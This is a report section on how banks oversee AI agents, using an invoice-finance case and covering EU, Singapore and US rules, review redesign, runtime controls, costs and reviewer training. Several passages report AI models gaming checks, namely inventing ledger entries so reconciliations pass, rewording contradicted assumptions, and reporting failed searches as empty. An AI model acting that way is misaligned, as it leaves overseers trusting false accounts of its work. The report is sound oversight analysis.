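### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to organisations, not individual managers. A *provider* develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and a *deployer* uses one in its work. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

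Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

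The Act does not define the necessary competence. Its preamble mentions in particular "an adequate level of AI literacy", which roughly means understanding how AI works and what can go wrong with it. A lending manager could learn that on a course and still know no accounting. The physicians who scored worse after flawed AI recommendations had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 seems to require the overseer to have at least some knowledge of the field as well, because it is hard to interpret an accounting finding correctly without knowing what it means for the accounts. The Act does not specify how much knowledge is enough.

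The Act requires more than one reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then generally confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Both make the same check, so the rule doesn't show how to divide the review of a conclusion among people from different fields.

Many financial uses are not high-risk under the Act. The table applies its list to a bank or insurer.

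| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act makes an exception |
| Assessing a company's request for invoice finance | Generally no, because the entry on credit covers only individuals |

The importer is a company, so the bank's agents would probably not be high-risk even if the bank were in Frankfurt. They might be if the importer were a sole trader, or if the bank also used them to assess a director who was personally guaranteeing the loan. If the orchestrating agent used the fraud agent's report to decide whether an individual could get credit, the combined conclusion would be an assessment of creditworthiness, even if the bank argued that the exception for fraud detection freed the fraud agent from special oversight.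 It would be safer to apply Articles 14 and 26 to the whole arrangement.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law passed that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products such as machinery.

### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and financial regulator. In its guidelines on individual accountability, MAS expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and to make sure those managers are suitable for their roles. In November 2025 it proposed separate guidelines on AI risk, which would cover AI agents and make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk.

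Under the MAS proposal, a firm would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. At the importer's bank, a manager's review nominally reduces reliance on the accounting agent, but the assessment would have to consider whether that manager can tell a sound report from a wrong one.

The United States has no close equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime for banks, though its regulators can penalise individuals. For many years the main guidance on models was SR 11-7, a 2011 document that called for "effective challenge" of banks' models. This meant critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" with the competence, incentives and influence to identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Under this approach, a bank could rely on a specialist team to examine a model, and the manager who used the results did not have to understand how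 the model worked.

In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are new and changing rapidly. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties. But the current model-risk guidance does not specify who at an American bank should challenge agents like the importer's, or what those people should know.

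The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, requires them under Rule 3110 to make reasonable efforts to ensure that supervisors are qualified, through experience or training, "to carry out their assigned responsibilities". In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. General-purpose agents may also lack the "domain knowledge" needed for complex tasks specific to the industry.

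FINRA's comment about domain knowledge concerns the agents, not the people who review them. A firm could respond by replacing one general agent with several specialist ones. This might improve the agents' work, but the reviewer would have to judge more specialised reports. The firm would therefore have to check whether its supervisors were still qualified for their assigned responsibilities.

### Who decides on a suspicious activity report

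The financial-crime specialist whom KPMG interviewed insisted that a computer could not make the final decision on a SAR. British law supports this view. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 generally require firms to appoint an individual as their *nominated officer*. Staff report their suspicions to this officer, who must decide whether there are grounds for a SAR. If there are, the officer must file one, and can commit a crime by failing to do so.

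An agent can gather evidence and draft the report, but the officer has to make the decision. The regulations require the officer to consider a suspicion in the light of "any relevant information which is available" to the firm. If an employee had reported doubts about the importer, the officer would have had to consider the shared director, because the bank had that information in the financial-crime agent's search log. An officer who read only the specialist reports might have missed it. In the actual case nobody had raised a suspicion, so this duty had not yet arisen.

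American rules place the duty to file suspicious activity reports on the bank. Under the manual that federal examiners use for money-laundering controls, the decision-maker may be an individual or a committee but should have the authority to make the final decision. A committee could include people who know different fields, whereas a single officer would have to ask them for advice. The manual also says that if a bank follows an established procedure and decides not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

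### A reviewer who knows only part of the answer

None of the provisions described above expressly covers a reviewer who is competent in only part of a combined conclusion. The FCA comes closest in its conduct guidance, where it accepts that managers will not know everything and expects them to seek expert opinions. But it wrote that guidance for managers who oversee a business, whereas the importer's reviewer has to decide on one file. The guidance also includes no test for when a lack of knowledge is serious enough to require an expert.

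Two other rules suggest a way to fill the gap. Article 26 of the AI Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a deployer can reasonably assign oversight to a group whose members know different fields. FINRA measures a supervisor's qualifications against the responsibilities the firm assigns, so a firm could give each person only the part they are qualified to judge. Neither rule expressly requires anyone to check how the parts fit together, so a firm that divides the work this way could still miss the importer's shared director.

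If a regulator investigated the importer's loan, the manager's signature would show little more than that a person had approved it. The accountable manager would need records made before the loss. No regulator has published a list of such records for this situation, but the following would probably help under a test of reasonable steps.

| Record | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Results from testing each agent on past cases, with the version and date | The bank had grounds for relying on the agent at the time |
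| A statement of which findings the reviewer could judge and who was responsible for the others | The bank had delegated each part to an appropriate person |
| The reviewer's questions to an accountant or investigator, with the answers | The reviewer had sought expertise where it was needed |
| Past refusals, and what the bank did about them | The reviewer had real authority |
| Results from seeded errors, including errors in how reports fit together | The review caught the kinds of error it was supposed to catch |

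These records can also count against the manager. Suppose tests with seeded errors had shown six months earlier that reviewers almost never noticed connected debtors. A manager who read that result and changed nothing would be in a worse position than one who added a check of the company register. A manager who avoided such tests for this reason would have no evidence that the review worked, and would have to explain why they had never tested it.

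The lending manager who reviewed the file has a narrower defence. They could reasonably say they had checked the product terms themselves, the bank had tested the other two agents, and the reports did not mention a common director. That defence would be much stronger if the file contained a message asking the investigator whether any of the retailers were connected with the importer, and much weaker if the note about the shared director had been on the screen when the manager clicked "approve".

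## Redesigning the review process

No regulator has told the importer's bank how to organise its review, and people in the industry disagree about whether a person reading each file should be the main safeguard. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought that the rise of agents called into question the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more weight on testing and monitoring.

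Members of the AI Consortium, the forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA, had similar doubts. According to the Bank's minutes of the February 2026 meeting, they thought keeping a human in the loop could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents and moved them from the back office to market-facing work. One member expected errors might become hard to detect, so firms would have to monitor the separate parts of a system in real time. In June, according to the Bank, members suggested more wargaming, in which people simulate how a system could go wrong, for example when it receives unexpected data.

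Others want a person to decide the cases that matter most. The MongoDB employee who wrote to The Business Times thinks a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, while assembling documents may not. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media authority, wants firms to build meaningful human control into their agents.

### Reading cases or testing the system

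The best argument for testing is that some faults are the same in every file. If the product agent counts connected companies separately, it does so for every customer. A manager who notices this in the importer's file protects one loan, but a test with connected companies could reveal the fault before the bank lends to anyone.

The best argument for reading cases is that a test measures the error rate but can't show which file is wrong. If the agents are right about 99 large loans in 100, the bank still doesn't know which one is wrong, and it may not get that loan's money back. A reviewer may also know something that no test included, such as that a retailer has stopped ordering.

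| Error | A reviewer who reads the file | Tests and monitoring of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| The product agent counts connected companies separately | Can catch it in one file, if the file mentions the connection | Catch it if the test files include connected companies |
| An update changes what an agent means by "overdue" | Probably misses it, because each file looks normal | Catch it if the bank compares results before and after the update |
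| A fraudster uses a new method | May notice something odd | Probably miss it until losses appear |
| The manager has heard that a retailer stopped ordering | Can use this knowledge | Miss it |
| A relevant fact stays in an agent's log | Misses it | Miss it unless the test checks what agents leave out |

Testing is also difficult. Naman Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (2026) summarises a workshop of more than 30 people from banks, an insurer, regulators and academia. In a poll, participants chose failures that appear only in live, connected systems as the most underestimated risk. They also thought it especially hard to say whether monitoring would detect harmful failures in time, and saw a need for standard tests of whether agents escalate cases when they should.

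The workshop discussion also raised doubts about human review. Panellists thought people could not produce or check enough test cases, and participants noted that human evaluators often disagree unless they have detailed instructions.

The two approaches miss different errors, so a bank that makes £5m loans needs both. But neither is likely to reveal the shared director while the name stays in the financial-crime agent's log, so the bank first has to change what reaches the manager.

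### What the manager is there to do

Mills's demand for a clear account of the human role has five parts, which the bank could answer as follows for the importer's request.

| Mills's requirement | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| What the manager does | Checks the product terms, checks how the three reports fit together, and decides on the cap. The manager does not vouch for the accounting or the financial-crime search. |
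| What the manager sees | A list of contradictions and unsupported assumptions, with links to the evidence, followed by the recommendation |
| When the manager can intervene | Before the cap changes. The bank's software keeps it at £2m until the manager decides. |
| How the bank records challenge | The file keeps each question, who answered it, the answer and what changed as a result |
| How escalation works | Each type of problem goes to a named expert with a deadline. If no expert is available, the cap stays at £2m. |

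The second answer puts the open questions first so that the manager can form a view before reading what the agents recommend. The third answer gives the manager real power, since a manager who saw the file the morning after the cap had changed could only object.

### The importer's file, step by step

Before the agents start work, software makes a shared list of every company and person in the file, with registration numbers, and adds directors and owners from the company register. The shared director is now in the file, but only as one name among many. Because different people can have the same name, the list should include dates of birth where possible and mark doubtful matches. It also defines terms that several agents use. For example, the bank's lenders might decide that companies with a common director count as one debtor for the concentration limit unless a lender agrees otherwise.

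Each agent then reports in fixed fields. The accounting agent's report might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Orders, invoices and delivery notes support the receivables |
| Assumption | The retailers are independent of the importer |
| Source | The importer supplied all the documents |
| Doubt | No retailer has confirmed its debt directly |

An agent can rely on an assumption without listing it. The bank's accountants, investigators and lenders should therefore write a standard list of assumptions for each product, and the agent should mark each one as checked, assumed or unknown. For invoice finance, an accountant would almost certainly include the assumption that the buyers are independent.

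Next, software compares every assumption with the shared list and the other reports. One assumption in the accounting report is that the retailers are independent, but the list shows the same person as a director of the importer and three of the retailers, so the software marks the assumption as contradicted. It also adds up the connected companies' debts, which come to 60%, and marks the 25% limit as exceeded. Neither check needs a language model. An AI critic could still search the agents' logs for facts that do not fit any field.

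Each problem then triggers escalation to the expert needed. A trigger based on the size of the loan, like the one in the FSB's draft, would send the file only to the manager. Here, the link between the importer and its customers goes to an investigator, the doubtful invoices go to an accountant, and the broken limit goes to the manager, who knows lending.

The manager is responsible for how the answers fit together. An accountant confirming a debt would normally ask the retailer, but the retailer's answer is weak evidence if the retailer and the importer have the same director. Once the manager points this out, the accountant can ask the haulier whether it delivered the goods. If the law prevents the investigator from sharing a suspicion, the manager can still use the fact that the companies share a director, because the company register is public.

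The manager then decides and records the specific reason. For example, the manager might write that three retailers with a common director owe 60% of the receivables, that the limit is 25%, and that the cap will therefore stay at £2m. An auditor would learn nothing from "Reviewed and approved". The bank should also review the money it has already advanced, since repayment may depend on the same retailers.

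Later, the bank tests the process with seeded errors and has domain experts do blind second reviews of a sample of files. If the experts find a problem that the comparison missed, the bank adds it to the standard list of assumptions. In time, the bank would have a list like the ones group auditors already use to check for sales between subsidiaries.

This process would still miss a retailer that secretly belonged to the director's brother-in-law, because the register would not show the link. A person might notice that three supposedly unrelated shops always order the same goods on the same day. The bank therefore has to give the manager and the experts enough time to follow up on anything odd, even when the software finds no contradiction.

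### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

The importer's agents only make recommendations, but a bank could also let its agents act. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a framework for agents that act, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial and technology firms. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) explains that the framework checks each action at runtime, when an agent attempts it and before it takes effect, because a model that passed its tests can still attempt a forbidden action in use.

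According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR has four components:

- *agent identity*, which establishes which agent is making the request;
- a *controls repository*, for the firm's rules;
- a *disposition engine*, which approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring;
- an *audit log*, which records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome in a form that makes tampering evident.

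Suppose the bank let its orchestrating agent change caps of up to £1m without a person's approval. If the agent tried to set the importer's cap at £5m, the disposition engine would send the request to a person because it exceeded the agent's authority. The audit log would help the bank prove that the agent had not acted alone.

But an agent can be authorized to act on a wrong conclusion, and a rule about amounts would not detect the error. The bank could add a rule that blocks any increase while the file contains a contradicted assumption. SAFR would then enforce the comparison described above.

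Whether this works depends on how the bank installs the framework. In one version, the agent produces a record before each action, and that record could include its assumptions. In the other, a gateway intercepts the instructions the agent sends to other systems. The gateway is easier to add to existing agents, but an instruction to change a cap would not normally include the assumptions behind it.

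SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape supervision.

### When the process fails

A bank also needs a plan for errors that reviewers miss. According to the Bank of England, a working group of the AI Consortium proposed four steps in June 2026 for when a system's output no longer matches expectations. The table applies these steps to connected debtors.

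| Step | At the importer's bank |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of failure | The agents are treating connected companies as separate debtors |
| Detect how it shows up, using observable signals | Several of one customer's debtors stop paying in the same week, or an expert finds a common director in a sampled file |
| Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it | The shared list, the specialist reports, the agents' logs and the version of each agent |
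| Apply controls chosen in advance to contain it | The bank pauses increases for customers with connected debtors and rechecks recent approvals |

The controls should be no wider than necessary. At the February meeting, some members of the Consortium worried that a kill switch, which shuts a system down completely, could stop payments across the financial system. If the importer's bank stopped all its invoice finance over one fault, honest customers might be unable to pay their staff. Pausing only increases in funding would limit new losses while existing customers kept the funding they had.

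### Checks that an agent can satisfy without being right

The redesigned process relies heavily on automatic checks. Accountants have used simple checks for centuries, such as comparing a ledger with a bank statement. Tests of AI in accounting have found that a model can make such a check pass while the accounts are wrong.

In 2025 Penrose, a vendor of AI accounting software, tested whether models could close a real software company's books month by month, which means recording each month's transactions and making sure that the balances agree with other records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' figures. Errors accumulated over later months until balances were more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. Each month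 starts with the previous month's balances, so an early mistake can affect all the later ones.

Penrose also reported that models invented entries to make the checks pass. If a ledger shows £6,000 more cash than the bank statement, an imaginary payment of £6,000 will make the two agree. A manager who saw only the result of the check would think the model had solved the problem.

Penrose had a commercial interest in the subject, and its models are now more than a year old. A newer academic test, *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found a related problem. It gave six models sets of invoices, contracts and bank statements from invented businesses. The models had to write the accounting entries, produce a balance sheet and report any contradiction between the documents. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of the ordinary cases.

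Some models wrote good entries but added them up badly. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was right 7% of the time when the model calculated it and 47% of the time when ordinary software calculated it from the model's entries. This supports having software rather than an agent add up the importer's debts.

The researchers also tried sending the result of a check back to the model. Software compared the model's balance sheet with its own entries, reported the differences and gave it one chance to revise. This raised balance-sheet accuracy by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But the models became worse at reporting contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash (which could be due to chance), 17 for Qwen 3 and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. That part of the test had only 23 files with contradictions, so 52 points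 means 12 files.

Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents they should have reported as contradictory. The same could happen at the importer's bank if the software asked the accounting agent to resolve its contradicted assumption. The agent might change "the retailers are independent" to "the retailers trade independently despite a common director", and the file would pass. A contradiction should therefore go to a person. If the bank lets an agent revise its report, it should keep both versions and prevent the agent from changing the shared list.

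The cited sources also need checking. Even when Gemini 3 Flash had the right accounts and amount for an entry, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. Software can confirm that a cited document exists, but an accountant may have to open it to see whether it supports the finding.

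Tumpati and colleagues used clean, artificial documents, and some of their models were small. Newer models still struggle with long accounting tasks. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the top model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria across 160 tasks. In a vendor's test reported by ERP News, models were more than 90% accurate at journal entries and classifying transactions but much worse at closing the month's books. Neither test is independent, since Mercor supplies experts and tests to AI developers and Ramp sells finance software. But both fit the academic finding that models are better at single entries than at putting together a full set of accounts.

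### What the review costs

The letter in The Business Times took its figure from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of a customer-service agent's variable running costs, meaning those that rise with the number of cases. Tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, make up another 20 to 25%. McKinsey does not name a bank, give a sample size or explain how it measured these shares, and it leaves out fixed costs, such as the data scientists who maintain the agent. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reviewing business loans.

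If the cost estimate is roughly right for customer service, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving the cost of tokens. A bank that wants to save money therefore has a strong reason to review less. McKinsey recommends reducing the number of exceptions and simplifying reviews. For customer onboarding, it expects experts in risk and other areas to review 10 to 20% of cases.

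Risk-based routing can reduce the load by sending experts only the files that need them. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 requests a month, and a full reading takes each person half an hour. With routing, 800 files raise no trigger, and a manager spends 15 minutes on each. The other 200 each take an hour of a manager's time and an hour of one expert's. Two experts also read a 5% sample of the 800, or 40 files. The last row of the table assumes that half of all files raise a trigger and that experts still read 5% of the rest.

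| Arrangement | Managers' hours | Experts' hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager reads every file | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| A manager and two experts read every file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Routing, with triggers in 20% of files | 400 | 240 | 640 |
| Routing, with triggers in 50% of files | 625 | 525 | 1,150 |

When triggers go off in 20% of files, routing takes 28% more time than having a manager read every file, but less than half the time of having a manager and two experts read every file. Most of that saving disappears if the triggers go off too often.

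A bank can reduce the number of triggers safely or dangerously. Adding dates of birth to the shared list would stop false alarms about people with the same name. Ignoring connected companies until they owed 70% of the receivables would also save time, but it would let the importer's request through. The monthly cost figures would look equally good in both cases, so the bank needs its later sampling to find what the triggers miss.

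Even the sampling takes time to reveal a problem. If eight of the 800 untriggered files contain an error, a random sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Over three such months the chance rises to about 70%, and the experts still have to recognise the error.

Files with more money at stake should trigger a review more easily. If a check takes an hour of an accountant's time and costs £100, it is worthwhile for a loan that could lose £3m as long as it prevents the loss more than once in 30,000 cases. For an overdraft that could lose £20,000, it would have to prevent the loss more than once in 200 cases.

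The letter in The Business Times also recommends considering the effect on the customer, how easily the bank can reverse the action, and how uncertain the result is. A calculation based only on the bank's losses would leave out the harm to a sound business that closed because the bank wrongly refused it a small loan.

Replacing human review with system testing would still cost money. Panellists at the workshop Goel describes noted the cost of testing, especially as AI moves from giving advice to making decisions, and warned that staff may find ways around the risk controls if testing is slow. A bank that budgets only for the agents and the manager's time will have no money for the tests or for the experts its triggers call for.

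## Training reviewers and keeping expertise in the firm

The redesigned process sends the importer's doubtful invoices to an accountant and questions about the shared director to an investigator. It therefore depends on the bank still employing people who can do this work without an agent's help, and on the manager understanding their answers well enough to combine them. The bank has to meet these needs separately, by replacing specialists who leave and by teaching managers what to ask them.

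### Talking about a field and practising it

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as its practitioners do without being able to do it. A journalist who has covered accounting fraud for 20 years might follow an argument between two auditors and notice when one of them avoids a question, but could not audit a company.

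Collins and Evans rank interactional expertise above what people learn from popular books or even research papers, because practitioners know a good deal that they never write down, such as which published results nobody takes seriously. Outsiders learn these things by talking with practitioners over a long period.

Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 with an imitation game. A judge put questions to two hidden people, one who shared an ability with the judge and one who only pretended to. Judges with normal colour vision did little better than chance at spotting the colour-blind pretender. Judges with perfect pitch, who can name a note by ear, could usually spot the pretender. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to exposure, because colour-blind people grow up hearing people talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch.

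Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, also took a test himself. He and a physicist from the field answered the same seven questions, and nine researchers tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

These tests show that someone can learn to talk like a practitioner without practising, but they are weaker evidence that such a person could oversee the work. Collins had far more contact with his field than any bank would give a manager, and the questions required no calculation. More importantly, nobody planted a mistake for him to find. A colour-blind person may discuss red and green fluently but not notice that a tin of red paint has a green label.

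The manager is in a similar position. Interactional expertise could help the manager see that the accounting report assumes independent buyers, because people can state and discuss that assumption. It would help much less in spotting a forged delivery note that looks wrong only to someone who has handled thousands of delivery notes.

Similarly, one developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology, and could check how the program behaved but not the code itself. Of the 20 developers interviewed, 19 said they gained some understanding before they delegated unfamiliar work, and 15 of them did so by asking AI for explanations. A manager who learned accounting from the accounting agent could learn its mistakes too, so the bank's accountants should do at least some of the teaching.

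### A syllabus for the importer's manager

The bank could reasonably aim to give the manager some interactional expertise in accounting and financial crime. The manager would learn each field's common errors, the questions that expose them and the answers that call for an expert. The training should also cover the ways agents fail, such as those in the last two rows of this table.

| Subject | Typical error | Question that may expose it | When to call an expert |
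|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The importer ships unwanted goods in December to inflate the year's sales | How much did the retailers send back in January? | Returns are high, or nobody knows |
| Accounting | A disputed invoice stays in the ledger as if the retailer will pay it | How much have the retailers paid since the date of the ledger? | Large, old invoices remain unpaid |
| Financial crime | The agent searches for the company but not its owners, or tries only one spelling of a name | Whose names did it search for, and in which languages? | An owner is missing, or a match is doubtful |
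| Financial crime | The importer pays far too much for its goods, which can be a way to move money abroad | What do other importers pay for the same goods? | The importer cannot explain the difference |
| AI agents | A news search fails, and the agent reports that it found nothing | Did the search find no results, or did it not run? | The log shows an error or no search at all |
| AI agents | The supplier changes the model | When did the bank last test this version? | The bank has not tested it |

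The manager needs more than a list of questions, because they also have to judge the answers. Suppose the accountant replies that the retailers have since paid 80% of the invoices. The importer could still have supplied that money itself, by sending it to a connected retailer that then sent it back. A manager who knew about this trick would ask where the retailers got the money, and the accountant or investigator could then trace the payments.

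People learn to ask such follow-up questions mainly from practitioners. The manager could spend a day a week for several months beside the accountants and investigators while they work on real files. The manager could also write down questions about old files before comparing them with an expert's. The bank should include some files with nothing wrong, or the manager will learn to be suspicious of everything.

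Training may also make managers overconfident. A manager who has learned a little accounting might settle a question that should go to an accountant. The bank can check for this by having accountants review a sample of the accounting questions that trained managers answered themselves.

### Whether the training would work

There is little evidence that teaching reviewers the basics of neighbouring fields helps them catch more errors in combined conclusions from AI agents. No published trial seems to have tested this, so a bank that bought such a course today would be relying on evidence from other settings.

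The most relevant experiment is probably the one in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid fail, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information behind its advice. The experiment was small, and its participants had learned the task. More checking also helps only if the person can recognise an error, and a lender looking at a ledger may be unable to.

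General AI training did not fully protect the physicians in the trial described earlier, but the evidence on how to practise a skill is better. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, on most of the dimensions measured. This suggests that the manager should question the file first and get feedback from the AI afterwards, although responding with empathy is very different from finding a false invoice, so the result may not carry over.

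A bank could fill part of the gap with its own trial. Suppose ten managers each review six seeded errors before the course and six different ones afterwards, and their combined catch rate rises from 40% to 60%. With only 60 errors in each round, the true improvement could plausibly be between about 2 and 38 percentage points. The bank should also test a group that has not taken the course, since managers may improve just from taking the test twice. It should count false alarms as well.

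### What firms are teaching

The Financial Services Skills Commission's *A Workforce Transformed* (2026) describes what British firms are doing about skills. The Commission, a non-profit body whose members are financial firms, prepared the report for the Treasury after speaking to 190 people from 113 organisations. Danske Bank put 1,000 staff through a workshop where they learned how AI developed, practised writing prompts and built an agent to plan a holiday. Lloyds Banking Group has opened an AI academy and reports that 98% of its staff have completed a module on working responsibly with AI.

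Such courses may make staff more comfortable with AI. Danske reports more confidence among staff and over 400 ideas for using agents. But an exercise in planning a holiday does not teach staff to question a set of accounts, and neither bank reports whether its staff catch more mistakes after the training.

The Financial Services Skills Commission considers knowledge of banking, insurance and investment crucial for challenging AI output. It lists ledger accounting and underwriting among the skills that people develop through both experience and formal learning. About 30% of the workforce did no learning in 2025 beyond what their employers required.

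The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* found that firms could expand upskilling more easily than formal reskilling. At the importer's bank, upskilling would mean teaching a lender to question accountants, while reskilling would mean retraining that lender as an accountant. Banks may therefore find it easier to train reviewers than to replace the experts those reviewers need.

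### How people lose skills, or never acquire them

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the basic problem, as it arises in industrial plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the faults the machine can't. These faults may require more skill than the old job did, but the operators now get less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

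Much of the evidence on how well experts resist bad AI advice comes from people who trained before AI could do their work. The next generation may not resist it as well.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impractical. Her essay offers arguments but no experiment, and it concerns industrial plants rather than banks. A plant operator may have seconds to prevent an accident, while the importer can wait a few days for an accountant to look something up.

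In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found a similar problem at a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, staff discovered that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. The researchers describe a loop in which reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what the software does and check its results less. They then lose skill and have to rely on it more. Staff and managers may not notice this while the software is working.

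That study covers one firm and relies largely on people's memories. Nobody measured the accountants' skills beforehand, so some may never have learned the work properly. The researchers also accept that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but they see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

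| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it fell by six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that regular use had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without AI.

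But this was an observational study, and other things may have changed. The second period included 74% more colonoscopies, so the doctors may have been busier. The rate with AI was also lower than the original rate without it, which could mean fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and the study can't show whether they would have regained it.

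A randomised experiment can rule out many of these explanations. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored 17% lower on the quiz. Much of the difference in scores may come from the errors that the group without AI had to fix on their own.

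The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

| How they used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
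| Started by asking questions, then gradually handed over the work | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Asked the assistant again and again to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

Only 26 people had the assistant, so each row of the table describes just a few of them. They also chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The table is a reasonable guide to how a bank might train its juniors, but it doesn't prove that one way of working causes better learning.

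In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions some readers' claim that the main result proves AI makes people slower and less capable. The programmers were told to work as fast as possible. According to Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works, the quiz covered ideas they had used only a few minutes earlier, so it could not measure what they would remember after a year in the job. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied newer coding agents and also concluded that they improve productivity but harm understanding.

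*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a much larger trial, in which about 1,000 school pupils received different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without help. The results for pupils and programmers may matter more to a bank than those for colonoscopy, because they concern people who have yet to learn a skill. A junior accountant who gets every reconciliation from an agent is in the same position.

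### Experts who could tell which faults mattered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give an example of what people with contributory expertise can add. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' versions.

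They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In one case, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem and concluded that no method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, but they listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have rethought the research. The human experts knew which faults were fatal. The importer's manager would likewise need an accountant to identify which of an AI critic's concerns were fatal.

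This evidence comes from only two cases. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but newer models might do better. They did not ask less specialised people to review the papers. A general reader might have rejected them too, since both were hard to read and exceeded the page limit.

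### The intelligent customer

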